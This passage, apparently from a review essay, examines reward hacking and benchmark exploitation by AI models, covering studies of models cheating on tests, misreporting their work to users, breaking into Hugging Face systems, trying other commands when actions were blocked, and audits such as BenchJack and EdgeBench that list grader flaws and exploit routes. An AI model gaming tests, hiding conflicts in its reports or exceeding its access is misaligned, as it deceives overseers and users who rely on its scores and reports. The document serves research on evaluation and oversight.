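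Models generally exploited their tests more often when the tasks were harder. Roth and colleagues made three games harder, for instance by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, and hacking increased for most models and games. Thaman also made tasks harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0 to 1.8 percent. An exploit may therefore mean that the honest solution was too difficult or too long for the model, which is nearly the opposite of what an impressed observer would conclude.

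Some of the behaviour counted as a "hack" is also tame. In the single-player games, models were told that they could use the files and were never told not to read them. In one Wordle experiment, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution in every run when the prompt included its location, which takes no cunning, and in no run when they would have had to look for it. The runs in which Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacks are better evidence of rule-breaking. Hacking was less common in those runs but did not disappear.

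### How a model arrives at an exploit

A language model can work out a new exploit during a test. Roth and colleagues created their bugs for the study, so the models can't have practised those particular ones. In Wordle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the game's code, noticed that a malformed guess would reveal part of the answer, and set out to use this. Blind search is unlikely to find an exploit on the first attempt, so the model must have connected the code with its effect on the game. Still, reading a short program and spotting a flaw that researchers left there to be found is a useful programming skill but only a small part of general intelligence.

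Some exploits take far more skill. Rogero describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Whatever the models' motives, this is strong evidence that they were good at breaking into computers. Practice may have contributed even to this skill. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months, and OpenAI had trained them during that time without noticing the exploit.

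Training can also turn an exploit into a habit. METR found that in one programming task, models often wrote code to read the answers as if someone had stored them nearby, although no one had. METR suspects that training had instilled this behaviour, which looks much more like repeating something that had worked elsewhere than like insight into the task. METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so any tendency to seek high scores must have developed earlier.

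Thaman compared two models that the company DeepSeek built from the same original network. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which learned its final behaviour largely from example answers, and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

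In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) watched such a habit form during training, which an observer of the finished model does not see. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems and rewarded it for passing a flawed set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86 percent. On a complete set of tests, which did not affect the training, its pass rate peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent.

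A model can also copy an exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and only 7 percent of agents working alone did so. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw the system accept a teammate's cheating, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

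Vaid considers whether agents cheat because they take the record as permission or because they learn a method from it. Both explanations have some support. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, without any example to copy. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated anyway. The agents wrote their own code, so copying took some ability. Even so, an observer looking at one agent's submission could easily credit that agent with finding a loophole that a teammate had pointed out.

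### Does written reasoning show intent?

Roth and colleagues argue that the hacks are mostly deliberate. Part of their evidence is that models write about the hacks in their reasoning. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves". Gemini 3.1 Pro decided against using a bug in Wordle because it would break the rules, then began investigating where the game stored the secret word. Other examples are more innocent, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 noting that it would check the files for hints. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of exploits by models that show their reasoning. These rationales typically presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

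A model's written reasoning is a more reliable guide to how it reached its answer on some tasks than on others. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. An exploit that takes several steps is probably similar, in which case the text is good evidence of what information the model used. It is weaker evidence that the model means by "cheat" what a person would mean.

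The most informative test comes from Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The instructions told models to follow the specification but also said that the task was accepted when all tests passed. Models were not allowed to edit the tests. Each of seven models had 120 runs, and a run counted as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one. Two other language models then judged the reasoning and final reports of those that cheated:

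| Model | Runs with cheating, of 120 | Recognised the conflict | Called its approach a hack or cheating | Explained the conflict clearly to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
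| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 84% |

In 97 percent of the cheating runs, the models' reasoning identified the conflict between the specification and the tests. Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. None of the 280 runs with this instruction involved cheating, whereas the five models that cheated had done so in 88 percent of runs under the matching original conditions. Ozer and Nti had not planned this condition in advance, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. The models had favoured the tests when two instructions conflicted, but they had no fixed tendency to defy the user.

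However, in 34 percent of the cheating runs, the model's reasoning recognised the conflict, but its report to the user omitted it or misrepresented the code. In one run, GPT-5.6 wrote that a special case "feels like cheating", then told the user that its program preserved a "calibration expectation". A model that merely thought the tests had priority could have said so, as Kimi K3 usually did.

It is unclear why a short instruction worked in Ozer and Nti's study when telling o3 not to cheat had so little effect. Ozer and Nti told models which instruction to follow and gave them an honest way to finish, while "do not cheat" does neither. Their models were also more than a year newer, and their tasks were much simpler than METR's.

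What models say about hypothetical cases is a poor guide to what they do, so asking a model about its intentions may reveal little about its behaviour. GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's workplace dilemmas, and usually gave moral reasons when asked to imagine having human impulses, but it cheated in 86 percent of the programming runs.

### Does repetition show intent?

Roth and colleagues also note that models repeat their hacks. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before first opening the solution file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and argue that the repetition is hard to attribute to chance.

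They are right about chance, but the boat in CoastRunners also repeated its circuit, so repetition could equally be a habit. A model that remembers its earlier games can also copy its own earlier play, much as Vaid's agents copied their teammates.

Vaid's experiments support this explanation. Some agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39 percent cheated. Most of the effect therefore depended on access to the earlier conversation. A stronger test of Roth and colleagues' argument would be to erase the model's memory of earlier games, or move the solution file, and see whether the model looks for the file again.

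### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers have misread behaviour in this way before. The paper compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

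The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The gorilla Koko learned over a thousand signs. By 1978, researchers thought they were close to conversing with apes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans had done. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted, which Summerfield and colleagues compare to reward hacking.

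They make four criticisms of the research on scheming:

- It relies on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.
- It often lacks control conditions. If a model underperforms after researchers tell it to, the result may show only that models follow instructions.
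- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- It uses words such as "pretend" and "willing" without enough evidence. A model can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster well need not be inclined to crime.

Summerfield and colleagues take the danger that AI could scheme seriously, so they want better methods. They also accept some reports of exploits, such as one study's claim that o3 often hacked its chess games against a strong program. It tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of them. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, since these may simply have been bad moves.

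Later work on reward hacking addresses part of this criticism. Roth and colleagues report rates for every model and detect hacks automatically. Vaid and, separately, Ozer and Nti preregistered their main hypotheses and compared conditions that differed in only one respect. The vocabulary has changed less. For example, some of this work uses the word "addictive".

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in the older studies. Their review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI escape human control, including reward hacking. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly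 plausible", based on two studies. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't cover the experiments of 2026.

### What mental terms predict

Other researchers think mental terms are justified here. METR writes that o3 "seems perfectly aware that it's cheating" on many tasks, and Rogero writes that many recent cases look "deliberate and premeditated". Researchers can use the experiments to check how well some of these descriptions predict behaviour, which is Dennett's test.

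If a model is trying to pass its tests by any means it can find, it should use exploits more when honest work gets harder. Both Roth and colleagues and Thaman found this. It should use exploits less when they are harder to find, which Roth and colleagues also found when they hid the solution file deeper. It should also look for another way when someone blocks the first. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried other commands. People who thought of an exploit as one fixed trick would not have predicted these results.

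Saying that a model "is trying to pass the tests" is useful shorthand, but describing it as desperate or trying to preserve itself leads to the wrong prediction about how threats affect its cheating. If models feared being shut down, threats should make them cheat more. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated in the registered runs did so 68 percent of the time without pressure and 67 percent of the time under a threat of shutdown. Roth and colleagues found that telling models their existence depended on winning made little difference, and that Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure.

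Beigi and colleagues have the best evidence that some of these terms also describe what happens inside a model. Throughout training, they asked their model about a fixed set of solutions to programming problems to measure whether it could tell right solutions from wrong ones, predict what the flawed tests would accept, and explain how to exploit the difference. All three abilities rose, in that order, before hacking became common. A high combined score predicted later hacking even when little hacking was visible yet. They also identified patterns in the network's activity that went with these abilities. When they removed the patterns, the model hacked less and could still program about as well.

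One of their examples shows why the submitted program isn't enough to explain a model's behavior. At step 40 of training, the model used a trick to make any answer count as correct, and its reasoning treated this as a valid solution. At step 140, it used the same trick but wrote that this did not solve the problem and would pass the tests anyway. Someone who saw only the programs would have to explain both the same way.

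These results come from models that the researchers deliberately trained on flawed tests, and other language models scored the answers. Summerfield and colleagues could still accept such evidence. They object to mental terms that experiments don't support, and as evidence of deception, they ask researchers to show that a system represents the facts accurately while giving a false account of them. The probes that Beigi and colleagues used could help to show that a system represents the facts accurately.

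### Good behaviour by mistake

Observers can also read too much into the absence of an exploit. A Qwen model that mistook an off-switch for an object to collect got the best safety score of the four models Çağatan and Zhao tested on that task.

Plain incompetence can also look like an exploit. Another Qwen model, without the written reasoning, averaged −9.1 on the hidden measure of progress in the boat race. Çağatan and Zhao call this "a clear exploit", but the model's visible reward averaged −19.9, so it gained nothing from the supposed loophole. When they told it to complete laps, its progress score rose to 22.0, so at least part of the problem was that it hadn't been told what to do.

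To rule out such mistakes, researchers need evidence that the model noticed the loophole and did not use it. Vaid provides this evidence for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

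## Audits of benchmark scores inflated by exploits

Most people who judge language models see only their scores on benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks that a program usually marks automatically. Buntz (2026) notes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that companies cite these scores in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose a model. An exploit and a legitimate solution can produce the same score, so an observer learns even less from a score than from the video of the boat in CoastRunners, which at least shows the boat going in circles.

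The usual statistical precautions don't show whether an exploit inflated a score, because an exploit that works every time gives a very consistent score. Someone has to check how the system got it. Researchers often skip even the statistical precautions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

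### When a score supports a claim

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition called protocol validity, under which a score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needs that ability to get the score. A benchmark's protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the files and tools an agent can use, the feedback it receives and how its work is marked. A benchmark with well-written questions still fails this condition if the agent can open a file with the answers.

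To decide whether a particular run breaks this condition, Shao and colleagues look for three things:

1. The protocol exposed a shortcut, such as an answer or some control over the scoring.
2. The agent used the shortcut.
3. The agent received credit for the result, as if it had shown the intended ability.

An exploit inflates a score only if the agent uses it. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, an agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The test files contained the expected results, but the agent didn't read them and wrote a program that actually combined the tables.

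When there is a score to compare with, Shao and colleagues also measure how much the shortcut was worth. They subtract the score on the same task without the shortcut from the score with it:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

In one example, a program receives data about several variables and has to work out which ones affect which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut, so about 97 percent of its score came from the order of the list. The code looked legitimate because researchers in this field often make assumptions about how variables are related, and a reader would have to know how the data had been generated to see the problem. Shuffling the variables removes the shortcut, much as a perturbation test would.

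### The lookup table that beat the physics models

*EdgeBench* (2026) reports a much larger gap, which appeared while researchers at the technology company ByteDance were building a benchmark of 134 long tasks. One task was to predict how a fluid flows behind a cylinder. After each submission, the agent learned how large its error was on every hidden case. One agent made more than 400 submissions, worked out the hidden answers from the errors, and stored them in a lookup table. The table scored 1.000, while the best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165.

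The method needs no knowledge of fluids. If a prediction of 5 is wrong by 2, the answer must be 3 or 7, and another guess will show which. Using feedback this way is sensible, and thinking of it shows some ability to reason. But the table would be useless for any other flow, and anyone who saw only the perfect score would think the agent had mastered the physics.

Shao and colleagues include this case among the five for which they could calculate a gap:

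| Shortcut | Score with it | Score without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty submission | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench: forbidden code moved to a folder exempt from checks | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench: lookup table of hidden answers | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| Variables listed in causal order | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: copying from the source paper | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

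These are individual cases, so they can't show how much exploits inflate scores on average. For the two EdgeBench tasks, the lower figure is the score of the best honest submission the researchers happened to see, and a better one would shrink the gap. The Frontier Science figures compare the average for runs that closely matched the source paper with the average for the remaining runs. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but the runs that found the paper may have differed from the rest in other ways.

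Other EdgeBench tasks rewarded luck. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, then submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In a task to control a two-legged walker, the judge always used the same random seed. One program scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged only about 12 over 100 other episodes. The reported scores would not have shown how many times the NetHack agent had submitted or how poorly the walker program did in other episodes. ByteDance's researchers found all these problems during development and revised or excluded the affected tasks.

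### When the agent did nothing

The largest gap in the table came from a scoring error, not an exploit by the agent. The task, from WildClawBench, was to summarise a chapter of a book. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring program gave it full marks.

A reader who saw only this score would think the agent had written a perfect summary. Shao and colleagues record whether a score was misleading, and they separately record how far the agent engaged with a shortcut, which in this case was "none". Without that second record, a reader who learned that the score was undeserved might wrongly conclude that the agent had fooled the grader.

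A broken grader can also make a system look worse than it is. In another AutoLab task, inconsistent lists of files could force a score of zero no matter what the agent did. Flawed tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined.

### How many passing runs are undeserved

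Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They had a language model judge each suspicious piece of evidence, then checked that the records it cited existed. The audit found problems in 431 runs, or 18 percent, but 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, which tests scientific research tasks. Two models passed 494 of 960 attempts at it, and 67.0 percent of those passes were problem runs. In most of the problem runs, the model had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

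Looking up the relevant paper is reward hacking only in a broad sense. A good researcher would do the same, and Shao and colleagues stress that ordinary searching can comply fully with a benchmark's rules. But looking up the answer invalidates the score, because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model could work it out independently. The score is still some evidence of the model's ability to find and use papers.

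Outside Frontier Science, the audit found problems in 100 of 1,891 runs, or about 5 percent. Even this rate can't be generalized to all benchmarks, because five of the collections contained only runs that someone had already picked out as suspicious. The paper's summary also reports exposures and reward hacking in 66.7 percent of AutoLab tasks (24 of 36). According to the paper's detailed account, these tasks had a shortcut available, but the agent wrote a genuine solution in several of them, so the figure describes flaws in the benchmark better than it describes the agent's behavior.

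The automated judge seems to have undercounted copying. When the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand, they found that the judge had flagged 29 of the 38 that copied a source and had wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that derived the answer. It flagged none of the other three, which answered from memory without using any tools.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, compared successive models. They examined 3,810 passing runs and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that mattered for the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, they took 49 tasks that several Claude models had all passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24 percent of them, and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73 percent. The next model, Fable 5.1, passed only 36 of the tasks and had violations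 on 4 of those 36.

Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but it passed 32 without a confirmed violation, compared with 13 for Fable 5. Fable 5 had used an exploit on 12 of the 13 tasks that it passed and Fable 5.1 did not. A model's score can therefore fall when it stops exploiting its tests, even as it solves more tasks without exploits.

OpenAI's models followed a similar course, rising from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then falling to 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues warn that the models ran with different software and different internet access, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the model itself. The figures still show that a newer model's higher score may come partly from more exploits, and that the pattern can reverse within one generation.

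### Perfect scores without a solved task

In April 2026, according to Buntz, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a program designed only to exploit the scoring of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving any of the tasks, it scored 100 percent on five benchmarks, roughly 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

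The team's paper followed in May. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe an automated auditor called BenchJack, which guides a coding agent through a benchmark's code, lists the flaws and builds a working exploit. It produced near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, again without solving a task. Only AgentBench, whose tasks vary a great deal, stayed below 90 percent. BenchJack reported 219 flaws of eight kinds:

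- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things that affect the grading.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader runs code or other input that the agent controls.
- Text in a submission can influence a language model that acts as judge.
- The grader accepts answers on the basis of loose text matching.
- The scoring rules reward something easier than the task.
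- The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions that it doesn't need.

The two most common causes of the near-perfect scores were a shared environment and reliance on results that the agent could have altered.

The audit undermines the otherwise good practice of requiring high scores on many different tasks to avoid reading too much into one exploit. The Berkeley benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop software and the command line. Scripts that can't do any of the tasks can get near-perfect scores on all of these benchmarks, which would otherwise suggest very broad ability. Adding more benchmarks doesn't strengthen the evidence much when they share the same kinds of flaw.

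However, this shows only what is possible, and does not show that published scores mostly come from such exploits. BenchJack studied each benchmark's code in advance and built a separate exploit for each. The exploits used only information and actions available to a model during the test, but a model working on an ordinary task may never look for these exploits. Wang and colleagues do cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' recorded history. Even if it would otherwise have failed those tasks, it would still have scored about 61 percent.

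The finished exploits are also much simpler than the process that found them. BenchJack used a capable coding agent to read unfamiliar software and revise its attempts, and the resulting scripts cannot do either.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

People who build AI systems can be misled by their own scores. In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and improved them by evolutionary search. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, the standard software (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

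Users of X soon tried the system themselves. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. He also noticed that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results. This, he wrote, "should make them stop and think". Clark mentions a user who examined some of the kernels and helped expose the problem.

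Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that this allowed the system to avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". A kernel that doesn't have to produce the right answer can be very fast, so a search that keeps the fastest candidates will favour it.

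Sakana's engineers knew how their system worked and had its code and test results, but they missed the mistake because they relied on a measurement that the search could exploit. Outsiders caught it by rerunning the kernels and reading the code, which required expertise in graphics chips but no theory about what the system intended. Some of the kernels may still have been good, since Clark called some of the results impressive and Sakana's admission covered only some cases. But nobody could tell from the original speed figures which kernels were sound.

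### Counting the same runs in different ways

METR reported o3's exploits in 2025 and faced a harder problem a year later. It summarises a model's ability by a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks so that METR can estimate how long each one takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to one half.

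When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
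|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first figure corresponds to about a day and a half of expert work and the last to almost seven weeks of full-time work, though both come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which partly explains why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

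Counting cheating runs as failures can underestimate a model. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting those runs as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Apart from sampling error and undetected cheating, the true score for honest work on these tasks should lie between the scores these two methods give, and only new runs without the shortcuts could narrow the range.

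METR instead looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. Both are reasonable guides, though those benchmarks could also have had exploits.

### How to score the skill of finding flaws

An exploit arguably deserves some credit, because finding a flaw can take skill. In METR's 2025 report, o3 was supposed to solve programming-contest problems but tried to replace the scoring function with one that always gave a perfect score. The replacement was the wrong type of function for the scoring program, and o3 showed competent debugging by identifying and fixing the mismatch. Its answers to the contest problems were trivial programs.

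Finding flaws in a benchmark is a real skill, but the benchmark score measures it badly. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a model that finds one flaw affecting all of them can get credit for 500 solutions, while a model that finds an equally obscure flaw in a single task gets credit for one.

A fairer approach would report two results. The first is the score on the original tasks once the shortcuts are closed, which is a stricter version of Roth and colleagues' count of wins without hacking. The second is the score on a separate test in which the assigned task is to find flaws. That test should use new flaws, count each one once and record how many attempts the model needed. Its instructions should also permit the model to exploit the flaws. Otherwise a model that finds a flaw but doesn't use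 it would look less skilled than one that does. BenchJack's audit comes close to such a test, because its coding agent had explicit instructions to look for exploits.

Shao and colleagues offer a rough scale that grades an agent's engagement with a shortcut in an individual run as none, passive, active or engineered. Engagement is passive if the agent happens upon useful information, active if it deliberately looks up the answer, and engineered if it builds a tool to exploit the shortcut. This scale would separate the empty summary from o3's altered scoring function.

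The grades still don't measure difficulty. Shao and colleagues give their highest grade, engineered, to an exploit in which an agent tried about 200,000 possible seeds for a random number generator until it found the one the task was using. The agent could then choose the best option every time, and its score rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. Recognising that the seed could be recovered took some insight, but the rest was blind search, so the grade is more informative when reported with the search budget.

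### Repairing a benchmark

The right fix depends on the flaw. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping grading files where the agent can't reach them, varying hidden parameters, limiting feedback that reveals the answers, and checking that a submission is valid before scoring it. *EdgeBench* did much of this by reducing or combining feedback, limiting the number of submissions, testing on several hidden seeds, and cutting off internet access where the answers might be online.

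These measures can make a benchmark less useful. EdgeBench is supposed to measure how well agents learn from feedback, so reducing the feedback leaves them less to learn from. Programmers also look things up constantly, so a test without internet access is a weaker measure of how a model would do in an ordinary job.

Hidden tests, which check a program on cases that the agent hasn't seen, are a common precaution. They help against a program that memorises the visible cases, but not if the agent can read the hidden ones or alter the grader. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) found that hidden tests only slightly improved the detection of reward hacking in programming tasks. A language model that reviewed the runs was highly effective at detecting it, at least in clear cases.

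Isolating the grader from the agent addresses the cause more directly, but it can take a lot of work to add later. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, new exploits got around the patches, and the researchers concluded that such benchmarks need a new design. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

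Luo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in three detailed repairs. A patch could block the recorded exploit but leave the same secret information available by another route. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and judged them by the original standard. With the final patches, no attempt reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate. They also check that honest solutions still pass. If no agent passes a task honestly after a patch stops the exploit, they don't consider the task ready for use, since it may have become impossible.

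Reviewing the runs can catch exploits that no one anticipated, but it takes time. For each model, METR makes about 1,000 runs, flags suspicious ones with software and by hand, and has several people check them. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Reviewers can also disagree. Two of Luo's co-authors independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, with one consistently stricter. Their automated judges matched the two reviewers in all 31 runs where the reviewers had agreed on the full label, but these runs were probably easier to judge.

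Wang and colleagues recommend attacking a benchmark before its release, as part of a checklist of 30 questions. Even a check as simple as submitting an empty file would have revealed the fault in WildClawBench. One audit is not enough, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents or scoring change.

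## Studies of how researchers and the press describe machines, and of better wording

A faulty speed measurement misled Sakana's engineers about their own system. Names can also mislead programmers about their own programs, as the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what they still have to prove, and are more likely to fool themselves than anyone else. McDermott advised them to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since revived the complaint, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). Mitchell argues that such terms are everywhere in AI and influence "our conceptions of how general those abilities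 really are".

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt raised a similar objection in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Researchers often make technical terms out of everyday words, such as "curiosity" for a kind of reward or "reading comprehension" for a set of questions about short texts. The terms then keep their everyday meaning, though no one has argued that it applies. This can hide an exploit. A program that answers the questions by using accidental clues gets a high score in "reading comprehension", and only people who know how the test works can tell that it may not comprehend much. Lipton and Steinhardt would keep such terms, which can be a source of ideas, but wanted researchers to qualify them.

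### Measuring human-like wording

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, introduced an automatic measure of how far a text presents a thing as human. It works on one sentence at a time:

1. Take a sentence about a technical object, such as "The model struggles with long texts", and hide the words "the model".
2. Have RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, estimate how likely various pronouns are to fill the gap.
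3. Compare the total probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with that of non-human ones, such as "it".

The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

A = ln(P(human) / P(non-human))

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one. In a random sample of sentences from research papers and news headlines, the average score was −3.28, which means that a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

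Cheng and colleagues then applied the measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 in computational linguistics, all from 2007 or later. Average scores rose over the years in both collections, with rank correlations between year and score of 0.54 and 0.63. Papers about language models scored higher than others. Among the ten largest fields in the first collection, scores rose significantly only within machine learning, so the overall trend partly reflects the growing number of machine-learning papers.

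The researchers also scored 13,719 news headlines about these papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, even when the comparison included only papers cited in the news articles. Verbs typical of high-scoring headlines included "beat" and "fool". This fits the Qbert coverage, where the loaded wording was often in the headline and the account of the method below it. Headline scores did not rise significantly over time.

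*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extended the count to December 2024 with a simpler measure, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above 0. Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, this share rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent two years later. For papers on large language models it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.

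These figures can't show whether the wording was wrong. "Learn" is one of the verbs that go with high scores, although it is an ordinary technical term in machine learning. One high-scoring sentence says that large language models "don't actually think" and tend to make things up. Its writer was warning readers against the impression that a high score is supposed to indicate. Some of the rise may be reasonable, since people have more reason to use verbs like "answer" and "explain" for a program that answers questions in full sentences than for one that sorts numbers.

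### Pressure to over-read results

Experts also have incentives to choose the more impressive description. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that several pressures push experts towards seeing signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in results that don't support it. AI companies compete for enormous revenues, and some have made AGI an explicit business goal. Researchers publish more papers than anyone can read, so social media influences which ones get attention. Leading conferences favour novelty and high performance, which rewards authors for overstating their results. Researchers are also as prone as anyone else to see human qualities in machines and to look for evidence of what they already believe.

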